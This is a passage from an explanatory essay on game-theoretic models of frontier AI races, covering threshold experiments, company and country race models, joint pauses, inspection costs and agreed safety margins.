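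These experiments don't predict how governments will behave. The students were anonymous equals playing for a few euros, with no inspectors and no way to punish anyone, and they all accepted the same odds. AI companies and states don't even agree that a threshold exists. But the experiments do show that people who face the same danger, and promise one another to prevent it, can still fail when each can save money by doing less. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives through treaties, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

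### Three companies racing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy all three. Danger grows with capability and the speed of development and falls as safety research accumulates, so the model has no fixed threshold. Each company chooses how much of its computing to devote to capability research.

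| Who sets the pace | Computing spent on capability research | Time to reach AI better than top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company, competing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under a common rule, the companies would accept another month's delay if it raised their chance of survival by 0.25%. A company racing on its own would require an increase of at least about 8%, because it might lose the prize by waiting and because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

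Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose to spend 50%. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that the prize drives them. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize explains less of the difference.

If one company alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound everyone. Gan also considers the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

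Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the companies to the common rule's pace, because none of them could get ahead. It would also give the findings to foreign rivals, whom this model leaves out.

### Two countries and a shrinking warning time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Those ideas run out as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to reach a leader that had stopped. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing first place.

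Such a one-sided pause, spent on safety research, cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 29%. A joint pause of 24 months cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI better than top experts. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, the chance rises to 99% for a race, 94% for the one-sided pause and 79% for the joint one.

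In a joint pause, each country could gain by advancing secretly. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, a race 1 unit and a successful secret advance 3.2. A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating no better than cooperating:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

That removes the profit from cheating on average, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

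Inspectors also have less and less time. The supply of computing keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months after two years. In month 18.9 that time falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring fast enough to deter cheating then costs more than cooperation is worth. Verified safety research in both countries postpones this point to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

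Rivals have less time when their computing power is more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at Gan's main monitoring cost.

Gan chose the values of survival and control for illustration, without evidence for them. Using the scenario's own catastrophe risks gives a very different window, from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so deadly that a country wouldn't restart development even after catching a rival cheating, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone.

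### Stopping alone or agreeing on a line

A careful developer that keeps a wide margin by itself may lose the lead to a careless one. In the two-developer example, if one developer stops at 0, the other goes to 4. The one that stopped expects to lose 0.8 units, and its rival expects to gain 1.6. But the chance of crossing the threshold falls from 53% to 40%, because the rival adds only half a step for each step the careful developer gives up. Restraint increases the total danger only if the rival's steps are more than twice as dangerous as the careful developer's and the rival doesn't realise it.

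The timing of one-sided restraint matters too. In Gan's two-country model, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader alone raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, although it lowers the risk from the leader's own development. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up then. A year's pause at the beginning does much better, at least if the danger ends once the first country arrives.

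Supporters of a wide margin can reply that they want an agreed line rather than a one-sided stop, and that rivals will agree more easily on a line that is clear, checkable and far from the danger. The experiments support the point about clarity, since half or more of the players bought exactly 15 chips when they knew the group needed 150. But a legal line can work like that known threshold only if crossing it brings a penalty. Slightly crossing a line set well short of the danger doesn't cause a catastrophe, so governments have to impose the penalty themselves.

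In the moderate two-developer case, a wider margin makes cheating more tempting but less dangerous:

| Agreed total limit | Safety margin | Cheat's net gain per small step | Chance that one full secret step crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 20% |

If the limit is set at the median estimate of the threshold, rivals comply mostly because they fear catastrophe, but a single step that inspectors miss carries a one-in-five risk of causing one. With a margin of 5, inspectors can respond more slowly, but the penalty must be larger. A low limit can also be harder to check, as with MIRI's cap on training compute.

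The argument for agreeing early is stronger than the argument that a wide margin is easier to agree on. Gan's leader has more time to respond to cheating when it is well ahead and computing has not yet grown much, and both advantages shrink if negotiators wait.

A developer could also hold back first to encourage others to do the same, as Anthropic may hope to do by delaying its next model. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, conclude that early and credible commitment helps groups cope with an uncertain threshold. In the 2011 experiment, when no player knew the odds, a group that contributed €6 in the first round contributed €26 in total, while one that started with €14 reached €118. But large first contributions may only have shown which groups were already willing to cooperate, and even the second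 group finished €2 short of €120.
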